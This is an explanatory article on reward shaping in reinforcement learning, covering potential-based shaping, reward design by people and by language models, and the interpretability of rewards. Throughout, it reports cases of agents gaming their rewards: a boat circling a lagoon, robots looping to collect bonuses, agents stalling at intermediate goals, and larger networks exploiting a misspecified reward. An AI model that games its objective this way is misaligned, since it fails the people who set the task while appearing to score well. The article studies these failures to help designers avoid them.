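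The cap allows the agent to skip parts of the environment. Suppose the cap on the value of entering a side passage is 5, while another route is worth 7. After enough visits to the entrance, the agent stops going in, so it never has to explore the rooms beyond. Gupta and colleagues proved that the main part of their bound on regret, the total return lost while learning, depends on the number of states left after this pruning rather than the total number.

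In simulations, the algorithm helped most in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was at one end, because the hint ruled out the other half. It helped much less in a corridor that led only one way. Estimates with a β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very inaccurate ones slowed learning. Skipping places speeds up learning but makes the agent less predictable, since it has learned little about them. An observer who knows the optimal policy can't rely on it to forecast what the agent would do if someone put it in one of those places.

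### A running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based shaping with direct shaping on a simulated humanoid robot. The base reward favored running and turning at commanded speeds and penalized jerky movement, excessive force and falling. Three shaping terms also rewarded an upright body, a body height near 0.60 m, and straight, symmetrical legs. Direct shaping gave the robot these rewards at every step. Potential-based shaping used the same three quantities as potentials, so it rewarded the robot only for improving them.

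They trained ten policies with each kind of shaping and ten with the base reward alone. All three groups performed similarly, though potential-based shaping gave slightly higher returns slightly sooner. Its returns also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the base reward alone. The robots also moved differently. Those trained on the base reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inwards, which both kinds of shaping corrected. Direct shaping produced an average body height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the height in the hint, while potential-based shaping produced 0.639 m.

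Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Performance changed far less with potential-based shaping than with direct bonuses. With large direct weights, the robots followed the hint and ran worse, especially when the hint was to stay upright, since a running body leans and sways. This fits the theorem, which holds for a potential of any size, whereas multiplying a direct bonus by ten can change the optimal policy.

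However, the theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment. Training was unstable when the shaping reward used the discount factor of 0.99, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping formula while the agent still discounted its return at 0.99. This adds 0.01 × Φ(s′) to the shaping reward, a direct bonus one-hundredth the size of the potential. The effect is probably small, but the experiment shows only that an approximate version of potential-based shaping is easy to tune.

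### Rewards tuned to one learner

Designers usually choose rewards by training an agent, looking at the result and trying again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues also examined whether such a reward works only with the learner it was tested on.

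Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the total time the agents spent without hunger during training.

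The ranking of reward functions changed almost completely when the discount factor or learning rate changed. The rank correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So a reward function that beat another at 0.99 also beat it at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward function averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

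Part of this is a change in the optimal policy, because most of the 5,196 functions were not potential-based versions of one another, and changing the discount factor can change which policy a reward favours. A comparison of four learning algorithms is more relevant to learned policies because it used 107 reward functions that all had the intended optimal policy, at least in the easier layouts. The correlations still ranged only from −0.08 to 0.25. However, the scores cover all of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learned as well as its final policy.

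Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The agents could have learned from the plain reward for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants shaped it. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

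A more basic problem in the study was that 53% of participants submitted a reward with the wrong optimal policy when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants had ranked the four conditions from best to worst without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

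Language models now automate this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round in which a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. With the same algorithm and amount of training, the resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

### Forecasting a policy before training it

Someone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour from its reward therefore also needs to know the algorithm, its settings and how long training will last. Even that may not be enough, because training also depends on a random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the agent's random moves. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) trained agents to recommend treatment for sepsis. Different seeds led to noticeably different recommendations for vasopressors,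 drugs that raise blood pressure, although the policies had similar estimated values. In *Why2Speak* (2026), language models trained with three seeds on each of two reward objectives differed more between seeds than between objectives. So few runs are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but they are a good reason not to attribute a behaviour to a reward when it was seen in only one run.

Rewarding the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random can reduce this variation. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) explains that this reward, called an entropy bonus, breaks ties between equally good actions and leaves a single optimal policy. In the 2 × 2 grid, the agent would go right half the time and down half the time.

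*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to make separate runs produce similar policies. It measures how much two runs differ in their action probabilities, averaged over the states that the trained agents visit. Because a run has no access to what another has learned, the method trains two value networks within each run and makes the agent's choices more random wherever the two disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance in return by about half, but learning was somewhat slower. An observer who has studied one trained agent could then predict another more reliably, although any randomness that remains after training makes individual actions harder to predict.

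## How can shaping replace the intended objective?

An agent that trains on R + F receives only the sum of the task reward R and the shaping reward F at each step. If the shaping reward is large enough, the policy with the highest shaped return may neglect the task. This is reward hacking, which occurred on a small scale in the grid experiment.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives a stricter definition, under which two reward functions are hackable over a set of many policies if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the first reward while lowering it under the second. If an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, every pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies in the same order.

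By this definition, even the corridor bonus of 0.1 for every move right is hackable, although it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Consider two poor policies that start in cell 3. The first always goes left, except in cell 3, where it takes the exit 1% of the time. The second moves back and forth forever between cells 3 and 2. The first has the higher base return (0.1 versus 0), but the second, which never exits, has the higher shaped return (about 0.47 versus 0.1). An agent early in training may well be choosing between policies this bad.

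### When the bonus outweighs the exit

Let the bonus for every move right be b, including the last move through the exit, with no penalty for moving left. From cell 3, leaving scores 10 + b. An agent that shuttles instead earns b on its second move, its fourth, and so on, which adds up to

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b/0.19 ≈ 4.74b

The two scores are equal when b is about 2.68.

| Bonus b | Shaped return, leaving | Shaped return, shuttling | Base return of the better choice |
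|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.47 | 10 |
| 2.67 | 12.67 | 12.65 | 10 |
| 2.68 | 12.68 | 12.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 14.21 | 0 |

Between the third and fourth rows, the bonus grows by 0.01 and the base return drops from 10 to 0. A designer who tracked only the best shaped return would see it rise from 12.67 to 12.69 and notice nothing wrong. The policy that achieves the highest shaped return switches abruptly, even though that return changes smoothly with b.

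The new optimal policy differs from the old one only in cell 3, where the agent now turns back. Someone who watched its first three moves from cell 0 would see what they expected. Close to the threshold, the two choices are worth almost the same, so which one the agent learns could depend on chance events in training.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.99, a bonus of about 0.21 is enough to make shuttling better, because the agent gives much more weight to bonuses it will collect later. Below about 0.62, no bonus is large enough, because a single bonus now is worth more than all the later ones combined. With no discounting, any loop that earns a positive total eventually outweighs any exit reward.

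In the lecture notes *Shaping*, Parr (2024) suggests checking, in the undiscounted case, that the shaping rewards around any loop the agent can repeat add up to zero. The step bonus fails this check because the loop from cell 3 to cell 2 and back earns b, while potential-based shaping always passes.

### A bicycle, a football robot and a boat

The best-known case of such a loop comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, a lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back, so the agent earned reward in the first half of the lap and lost none in the second. Randløv and Alstrøm added that circles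 of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle, which made the loop easy to ride.

Later accounts change the details. Parr attributes the circling to a bonus for balancing, and other writers say the agent circled the goal. The original version is most like the corridor example, because the fault was rewarding progress without penalizing its loss.

A second case, from Ng and colleagues, is a robot footballer that was meant to score goals. As Parr retells it, the designers added a reward for getting the ball, and the agent "vibrated" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. A potential for having the ball would have rewarded the robot for gaining it and penalized it for losing it, so repeated touches would have earned no net reward. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known faults of this kind to shaping rewards that did not come from a potential.

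Whether the third case is a shaping failure, as it is often described, depends on who chose the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

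DeepMind (2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But OpenAI had added nothing to the game's score, which it had assumed reflected the aim of finishing the race. For OpenAI, the fault was therefore in the base reward R, even if the game's makers had placed the targets as hints about the route. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed it, because any potential would have preserved the advantage of circling in the lagoon.

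These stories each involve one agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem more systematically. They varied agents' abilities in four simulated environments by, for example, enlarging their networks or training them for longer. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of ability.

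One of their tasks was to control some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge, while larger ones learned to hold cars back on the ramp so that the highway traffic stayed fast. All the networks were trained with the same reward, so testing it on the smaller ones would not have revealed the fault.

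### Treating means as ends

A designer usually adds a bonus to a state because that state leads to something good. The bonus then represents the state's value, but the agent receives it as immediate reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which slightly confusing value with reward produces the worst possible result, even though one might hope that rewarding states people value would lead an agent to work through a task as a person would.

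The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. Performance is the average reward per step over an endless run.

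Suppose M = 100 and ε = 1/98. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 100 steps, an average of 0.99 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

Marklund and colleagues define value here by subtracting the best average reward from each step's reward and summing the results under the optimal policy. Only differences in value between states matter, so the table sets the value of the common state to zero.

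| State | Reward r | Value V∗ | Blend with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.02 | 3.90 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.01 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal has a negative reward but is worth almost as much as the terminal goal, because the agent is one step away from 100. A reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, it equals

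(1 − β)r + βV∗

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent trains on value alone.

The last column of the table shows the blend for β = 0.05. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages 3.90, while one that completes the cycle averages (3.90 + 99.95)/100, or about 1.04. Staying is therefore the best policy under the blend, even though it has the lowest possible average under the true reward. With these numbers, staying becomes the best policy when β reaches about 0.02.

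By the theorem, this can happen at any degree of conflation above zero. For any minimum degree β∗ > 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under r̂ has a true average reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues prove this for ε < β∗/3 and M > 9/β∗², conditions that are sufficient but far from necessary. With M = 100, they cover only degrees above 0.3, although direct calculation puts the switch near 0.02.

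Two features of the environment make it this sensitive. First, the agent can spend at most 1% of its time at the high-reward terminal goal, so even a reward of 100 there adds only 1 to its average. Second, the agent can spend unlimited time in another state, which has high value but below-average reward. A small reward on every step there outweighs a large reward on one step in a hundred.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in larger environments with these features, but they proved the theorem only for the three-state example. They also say that a real reward function is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The theorem therefore shows that slightly conflating the two can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

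### Value as a bonus and value as a potential

This result is consistent with the advice of Ng and colleagues to choose a potential close to V∗, because a potential rewards the agent for the change in value when it moves, while a bonus rewards it for being in a valuable state.

In the three-state example, a potential equal to V∗ gives the agent a shaping reward of 97.02 for entering the instrumental goal, 1.99 for moving on to the terminal goal, and −99.01 for returning to the common state. These rewards add up to zero, so the full cycle still averages 0.99. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets no shaping reward, because its potential does not change, and still averages −1. If V∗ were instead used as a bonus with a weight of 0.05, that agent would receive an extra 4.85 on every step.

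In the corridor, a potential equal to V∗ turned the reward into 0 for each move right and a negative number for each move left. Each number is the move's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action in that state. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Knox and others noted that training on the exact advantage keeps the optimal policies. But when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, agents did badly in a set of episodic tasks.

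Shaping rewards from a potential cancel around every loop even if the potential is wrong, but those from an advantage estimated separately for each state and action may not. Small errors in the advantage can therefore let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop.

### How human choices can create the fault

After the boat experiment, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. Feedback helps communicate aims that are hard to write down, but it can also confuse what people want for its own sake with what they choose as a means to something else. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables, when she might have wanted a healthier ice cream.

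A common way to learn a reward from people is to show them pairs of short clips and ask which they prefer. The learning program assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and usually choose the higher total. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also consider where a clip ends, and judge it by

reward during the clip + V∗(final state)

A person who sees the agent pick up a key can reasonably prefer that behavior because they expect the agent to open the door next. The program's model doesn't include that expectation, so the program attributes the person's preference to the reward.

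In the simplest case, each clip shows a single move and both clips start in the same state, so the reward for that state cancels. The person therefore compares V∗ for the two final states, while the program treats this as a comparison of rewards. With unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals V∗ plus a constant, and the degree of conflation is 1.

In the three-state example, a person with perfectly accurate expectations would teach the agent to stay at the instrumental goal forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/98, an M slightly above 1.01 is enough. More comparisons would not help, because the program's assumption about how people choose is wrong. Longer clips should reduce the conflation of reward and value, since more of each judgement then depends on reward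 inside the clip, but Marklund and colleagues expect some conflation to remain.

They also point to Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key to complete the level, one agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. The agent could stand on the rung indefinitely, while completing the level ended the game, so both risky features were present. The video suggests that conflation was the cause, but no one has measured how much of the learned reward was value.

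Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to a hypothetical therapy program for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices would probably be high for a short period of resistance, since it is a step towards recovery. But cured patients leave, and the program stops receiving rewards for treating them. The policy with the highest learned reward might therefore keep prompting short periods of resistance and never move on to longer ones. A company could correct this once it noticed, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the program might then settle on another intermediate step.

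### Bonuses in rewards for driving

Researchers who train driving agents often combine several aims and hints in one reward. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, summarises a 2023 review by him and four colleagues. Of the 19 papers they covered, 13 used reward shaping, for example to keep a car near the centre of its lane or away from other vehicles. Of the ten papers they examined in detail, eight used shaping. Only two of these eight acknowledged the shaping, and none explicitly separated it from the true reward, used a recognised method to protect the optimal policy, or discussed the need for such a method.

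The review also tested whether the rewards ranked outcomes as people would. It compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored the crashing car higher. In Knox's illustration, the crashing car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0.

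Arriving safely usually scores higher still, so the optimal policy need not crash. The ranking matters when the agent cannot be sure of arriving, as in real traffic, and has to decide how much risk to accept. To measure this, the review calculated the mix of safe arrivals and crashes that scores the same as staying parked under each reward function.

One of the two functions that ranked the parked car above the crash gives 1 for crossing a junction, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Ignoring the small step penalty, ten safe crossings and one collision total zero. Despite passing the ranking test, the function therefore scores a car that collides once in every eleven crossings no lower than one that never sets off.

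These results describe the reward functions, not the behavior of cars trained on them, and the review did not isolate the effect of shaping. Some functions may have set the crash penalty too low. But in several of them, rewards for progress or speed could offset the penalty for a crash. Another function, for example, gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at full speed offset a crash.

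### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions from a task description, but they make some of the same mistakes as people. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for nine grid tasks and four simulated robots. They found two recurring faults in its first attempts. In "reward flooding", the agent accumulates bonuses without completing the task. In the other, the reward code relies on a wrong interpretation of the information it receives from the environment, such as the meaning of an action or an observation.

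Agents could do worse with a model's first attempt at a reward than with the plain reward. In a small grid where they had to cross a strip of lava through a gap, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the plain reward and 38.2% with a model-written one. In an easy task with a key and a door, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. The results varied widely across the ten training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 31 percentage points in three of these four conditions. Lower success also does not prove that the bonuses changed the optimal policy, since a poor bonus can slow learning without changing that policy.

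Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its reward up to three times using feedback from training. They trained an agent briefly and compared its mean shaped reward with its success rate. If the reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%, the feedback included a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. On a larger key-and-door task, agents trained with the revised rewards succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% without shaping.

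It is less clear how much of this improvement came from diagnosing faults in particular rewards. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes to the prompt recovered much of the gain. When Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro received the same guidance at their first attempt, further revision had mixed effects on two tasks, and none of the six comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Generating several rewards within the same training budget worked about as well as revising one.

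The warning gave false alarms for walking and running robots. These robots earn reward continuously and have no simple test of success, so a high reward with no recorded success is normal for them.

Wang and colleagues point out that these rewards don't guarantee policy invariance, even when the model gives each bonus only once. Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it in a loop but can still change which outcome scores highest. In the earlier example of a cell with exits worth 10 and 5, a one-time bonus of 6 for taking the poorer exit would raise its score to 11 and make it the better choice.

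### The case for direct bonuses

Given these failures, Knox generally advises designers not to shape rewards, but to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them. Many practitioners have good reasons to shape rewards anyway. Direct bonuses are easy to write and can determine whether an agent learns. The agents that went from 2.3% to 97.6% success trained on rewards with no guarantee. An agent that never finds the door also fails to meet the intended objective, just like one that circles in front of it.

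Direct bonuses also do not always distort behaviour. They did little harm in the pole-balancing task and, when well tuned, on the humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping has problems too, such as the early deaths in lava.

The strongest argument for direct bonuses is that designers can test the result, but this works only if they measure success separately from the shaped reward. In the corridor with a bonus of 3, the agent's shaped return is 14.21 and its base return is 0, so the fault is visible only in the base return. Yet three of the eight driving papers that used shaping reported performance as accumulated reward. Knox recommends writing an unshaped reward first, adding the shaping as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. Learning a separate value for each part of the reward can also show which part is influencing the agent's choices.

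Testing is a good defence for a game or a grid puzzle, where success is easy to record and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker in the therapy example, where a patient's progress may look good for months, and in driving, where serious crashes should be too rare to show up in a short test. Passing a test is also weak evidence about a different agent or setting, since a small change can alter the optimal policy. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.5 is harmless at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 the optimal policy is never to leave.

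## Can a shaped reward be made easier to read?

A shaped reward that helps an agent learn quickly can be harder for people to read than the base reward. This happens in the corridor when the potential equals the optimal value V∗. The agent can then find the best move by looking only one step ahead. The table compares the resulting shaped rewards with the base rewards.

| Cell | Base reward, right | Base reward, left | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left |
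|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 |

A reader can see from the last two columns that the agent should always move right, but not why. With shaping, leaving earns 10 − 10 = 0, the same as every other correct move, so the exit no longer stands out. A reader might guess that the designer wanted to keep the agent away from something at the left end. The base reward makes the aim obvious, but the reader also needs a map to work out how the agent should act.

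The shaped reward also takes longer to read. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would have 100 non-zero entries, while the base reward would still have one.

### Rewarding only a few states

In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) looked for a compromise between these two kinds of reward. Their method, EXPRD, is for a teacher who has already solved the task and wants to write a reward for another learner, who may be a person, such as a student playing an educational game. They call a reward "explicable" if it is informative and sparse, although other researchers use the word for behaviour that matches an observer's expectations.

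EXPRD requires invariance, which here means that every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the base reward. This is weaker than the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because some of the original optimal policies may stop being optimal. In a grid with two equally good routes, for example, the new reward may make only one of them optimal. EXPRD enforces invariance by making the teacher's chosen action in each state beat every wrong action by at least the smallest gap between a right and a wrong action in that state under the base reward.

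EXPRD measures sparseness by counting the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. The teacher sets a budget B for the number of these states, excluding the goal. Devidze and colleagues describe sparseness as "a proxy for ease of interpretability".

Informativeness measures how soon the rewards show that an action is wrong. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of the immediate reward and the next h rewards, if the agent takes action a and then follows the teacher's policy π. The h-step optimality gap is

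δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

In cell 0 of the corridor, the wrong move is to bump into the wall. Under the base reward, the gap for this move is 0 for h = 0, 1 and 2, because the agent can't reach the exit that soon whichever move it makes first. At h = 3 the gap is 7.29, because only the agent that went right has reached the exit. From h = 4 onwards it is 0.73, the full difference between the two action values. With V∗ as the potential, the gap is 0.73 at every h. Devidze and colleagues prove that this potential gives the full gap at every h in any task of this kind.

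In their experiments, EXPRD scores a reward by adding up

−max(0, δ∗(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

over a chosen set of horizons h, all states and all wrong actions, where δ∗ is the full gap under the base reward. A reward therefore loses points wherever its h-step gap falls short of the full gap. The highest possible score is 0, which the V∗ potential always reaches.

Once the teacher has fixed which states may carry rewards, a standard solver can find the reward values that maximise this score while preserving invariance. Choosing the states is harder, because a grid with 48 cells besides the goal has about 1.7 million possible sets of five. EXPRD therefore chooses greedily, adding whichever state raises the score most until it has used the budget. Choosing five states this way takes 230 runs of the solver. Devidze and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the greedy choice achieves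 at least a certain fraction of the best possible improvement.

The corridor is small enough to work out the answer by hand. With a budget of one extra cell and the horizons used in the experiments (1, 4, 8, 16 and 32), the greedy step picks cell 0. One reward with a perfect score gives 10 for leaving, −1.71 for moving right in cell 0, −0.9 for bumping into the wall, and 0 for any other move. This reward works because an agent in cell 1 that looks one move ahead sees that going left leads to a penalty.

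This reward is invariant, fully informative and sparser than the V∗ version, but it is misleading to read. In cell 0 the correct move has a larger penalty than the move into the wall, so a reader who judged each move by its own number would choose the wrong one. A larger penalty for hitting the wall would fix this without changing the score, but the method does not favour that version. With this budget, every reward with a perfect score penalises the correct move in cell 0.

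### Four rooms and a key

Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD on a four-room grid with 49 states (7 × 7). The base reward is 10 for moving right from the top right cell and 0 for any other move, and 10% of the agent's moves go in a direction it did not choose. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward, measured performance by the base reward, and averaged the results over 40 runs.

Devidze and colleagues hand-crafted one of the rewards. They scored the cells by how useful they seemed, with high scores for room entrances, and picked the top five. In each of these, they gave +1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other. Agents trained on this reward learned suboptimal behaviour. A likely cause is a loop like the one in the corridor, here through a doorway and back. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring random moves, such a loop earns bonuses worth about 10.3, slightly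 more than the reward of 10 at the goal.

EXPRD then chose new reward values for the same five cells, and the agents learned to reach the goal. So the designers had picked suitable cells but assigned them the wrong values. When EXPRD also chose the cells, a budget of three cells worked about as well as the five hand-picked ones. A reward within that budget has at most 16 non-zero entries, counting the goal, out of 196 combinations of state and action.

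In the second task, an agent moving along a line from 0 to 1 has to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to a goal between 0.9 and 1. Because the agent can be at any point on the line, Devidze and colleagues designed the rewards on a simplified version with 20 locations, each with and without the key. Agents trained on the base reward did not learn the task. Those trained on a sparse reward with a budget of five learned much better, as did those trained with a potential. The sparse reward gave a large bonus for the "pick" action at the key's location, which readers could easily recognise as a step in the task.

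### Rewards that follow the learner

An EXPRD reward stays the same throughout training, even after the agent has learned what part of it was meant to teach. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the teacher redesign the reward as the learner's policy changes. In its simplest form, their new measure of informativeness adds up, for each state,

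π(a)² × [A(a) − average A] × [R(a) − average R]

over the actions a. Here π(a) is the probability that the learner takes the action, A(a) is the action's advantage under the teacher's policy, and R(a) is its reward in the new design. Both averages use the learner's own action probabilities. The measure gives more weight to states that the learner and the teacher's policy both visit often.

In cell 3 of the corridor, the advantage is 0 for moving right and −1.9 for moving left. If the learner picks each move half the time, making the reward for right 1 higher than for left adds about 0.24 to the measure, before weighting by visits. If the learner goes right 99% of the time, the same difference adds only about 0.0004. The teacher therefore gains more by using the reward to correct mistakes elsewhere.

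Devidze and colleagues limited the structure of the rewards to keep them interpretable. In the four-room task, they divided the grid into nine blocks and the goal cell, and gave each action the same reward throughout a block, so they had 40 reward values to choose. In a version of the key task, they used a small decision tree to group the states by features such as whether the agent had the key, which reduced the number of values to 15.

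Agents learned faster with these rewards than with fixed EXPRD rewards or the base reward. The advantage was larger when the agents started with different flawed policies, such as often taking the wrong action at a doorway. But anyone checking what an agent was trained on now has to read a series of rewards instead of one, and the series differs between agents. Devidze and colleagues also warn that changing the reward could make learning unstable.

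### Searching for a simpler equivalent

A designer can also train the agent on whatever reward works and simplify it afterwards for human readers. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this by searching for a potential Φ that makes

R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

as simple as possible. The simplified reward has the same optimal policies as the original. If a potential made the original hard to read, subtracting the same potential recovers the base reward. The method only needs to evaluate R′, so it also works on a reward that is itself a neural network.

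They define simplicity in two ways. The sparsity cost is the average of f(r) over a set of moves, where r is the simplified reward and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The smoothness cost is the average of f(rₜ − rₜ₊₁), which is low when the reward changes little from one move to the next. They intend a low value of either cost to be a sufficient sign that a reward is readable, but not a necessary one, since a reward can be easy to understand for other reasons. They suggest showing the user the simplified reward that does best on each cost.

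In the corridor, the two versions of the sparsity cost disagree about which reward is simpler.

| Reward | Non-zero entries | Average size | Average log(1 + size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 1 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Shaped with V∗ | 4 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

By average size, the V∗ version is simpler than the base reward, even though it has four times as many non-zero entries. No other potential gives a lower average. A search that minimises average size would therefore turn "10 for leaving" into the table of penalties that obscures where the exit is. By the logarithmic measure, the base reward is simpler, because a single large number counts for less. In a corridor of eight or more cells, the base reward is simpler by average size too, because the V∗ version has a penalty in every cell.

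Jenner and Gleave found little difference between the two versions on 10 × 10 grids. In one grid, the original reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They obscured it with potentials based on the distance to the goal, on the negative of that distance, and on random numbers. In each case the search recovered something close to the original. It did the same in a second grid, where the original reward encouraged the agent to follow a diagonal path.

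Jenner and Gleave then applied the search to rewards that a program had learned from simulated feedback. In the same grids, rewards learned from comparisons between runs still looked very noisy after the search, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. Rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and no potential could make them match it. They conclude that these programs had not simply learned the true reward plus a potential. When the search fails to simplify a reward, that can therefore be a sign that the reward is wrong.

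The results were better in Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car. One reward came from comparisons based on the true reward, and another from comparisons based on the true reward plus a V∗ potential, added to imitate people who give credit for progress. Both rewards were much simpler after the search, especially the second, though some noise remained. The sparsity cost worked better here than the smoothness cost.

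Mountain Car has infinitely many possible moves, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward only along runs by an expert policy. Such plots can make a reward look simpler than it is. Along the best path through the corridor, the V∗ version gives 0, 0, 0, 0, which is as simple as possible by both measures but gives a reader no information about the task. For any reward, even a badly wrong one, a suitable potential can produce all zeros along a single path that reaches the exit without revisiting a cell. The Mountain Car plots did not become completely flat, but a simple curve along expert runs is still weak evidence that a reward is correct.

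### What a learned reward responds to

Even a sparse, noise-free plot does not show which features of the environment a learned reward depends on. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for these features with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They then tested their interpretations on images they edited by hand.

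In one grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. Its predictions closely matched the true reward, but saliency maps showed that it relied almost entirely on the second image. The agent hides the block when standing on it, so they guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not.

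The edited images supported this. With no goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1. With two blocks, it gave a reward close to 0 when the agent reached one of them, because the other was still visible. With many blocks, it gave a large negative reward. So the reward was sparse, correct in the original grid, and simple enough to state in one sentence, but it followed a rule that no designer had intended. If the grid had contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, this reward would have encouraged the agent to go to that object.

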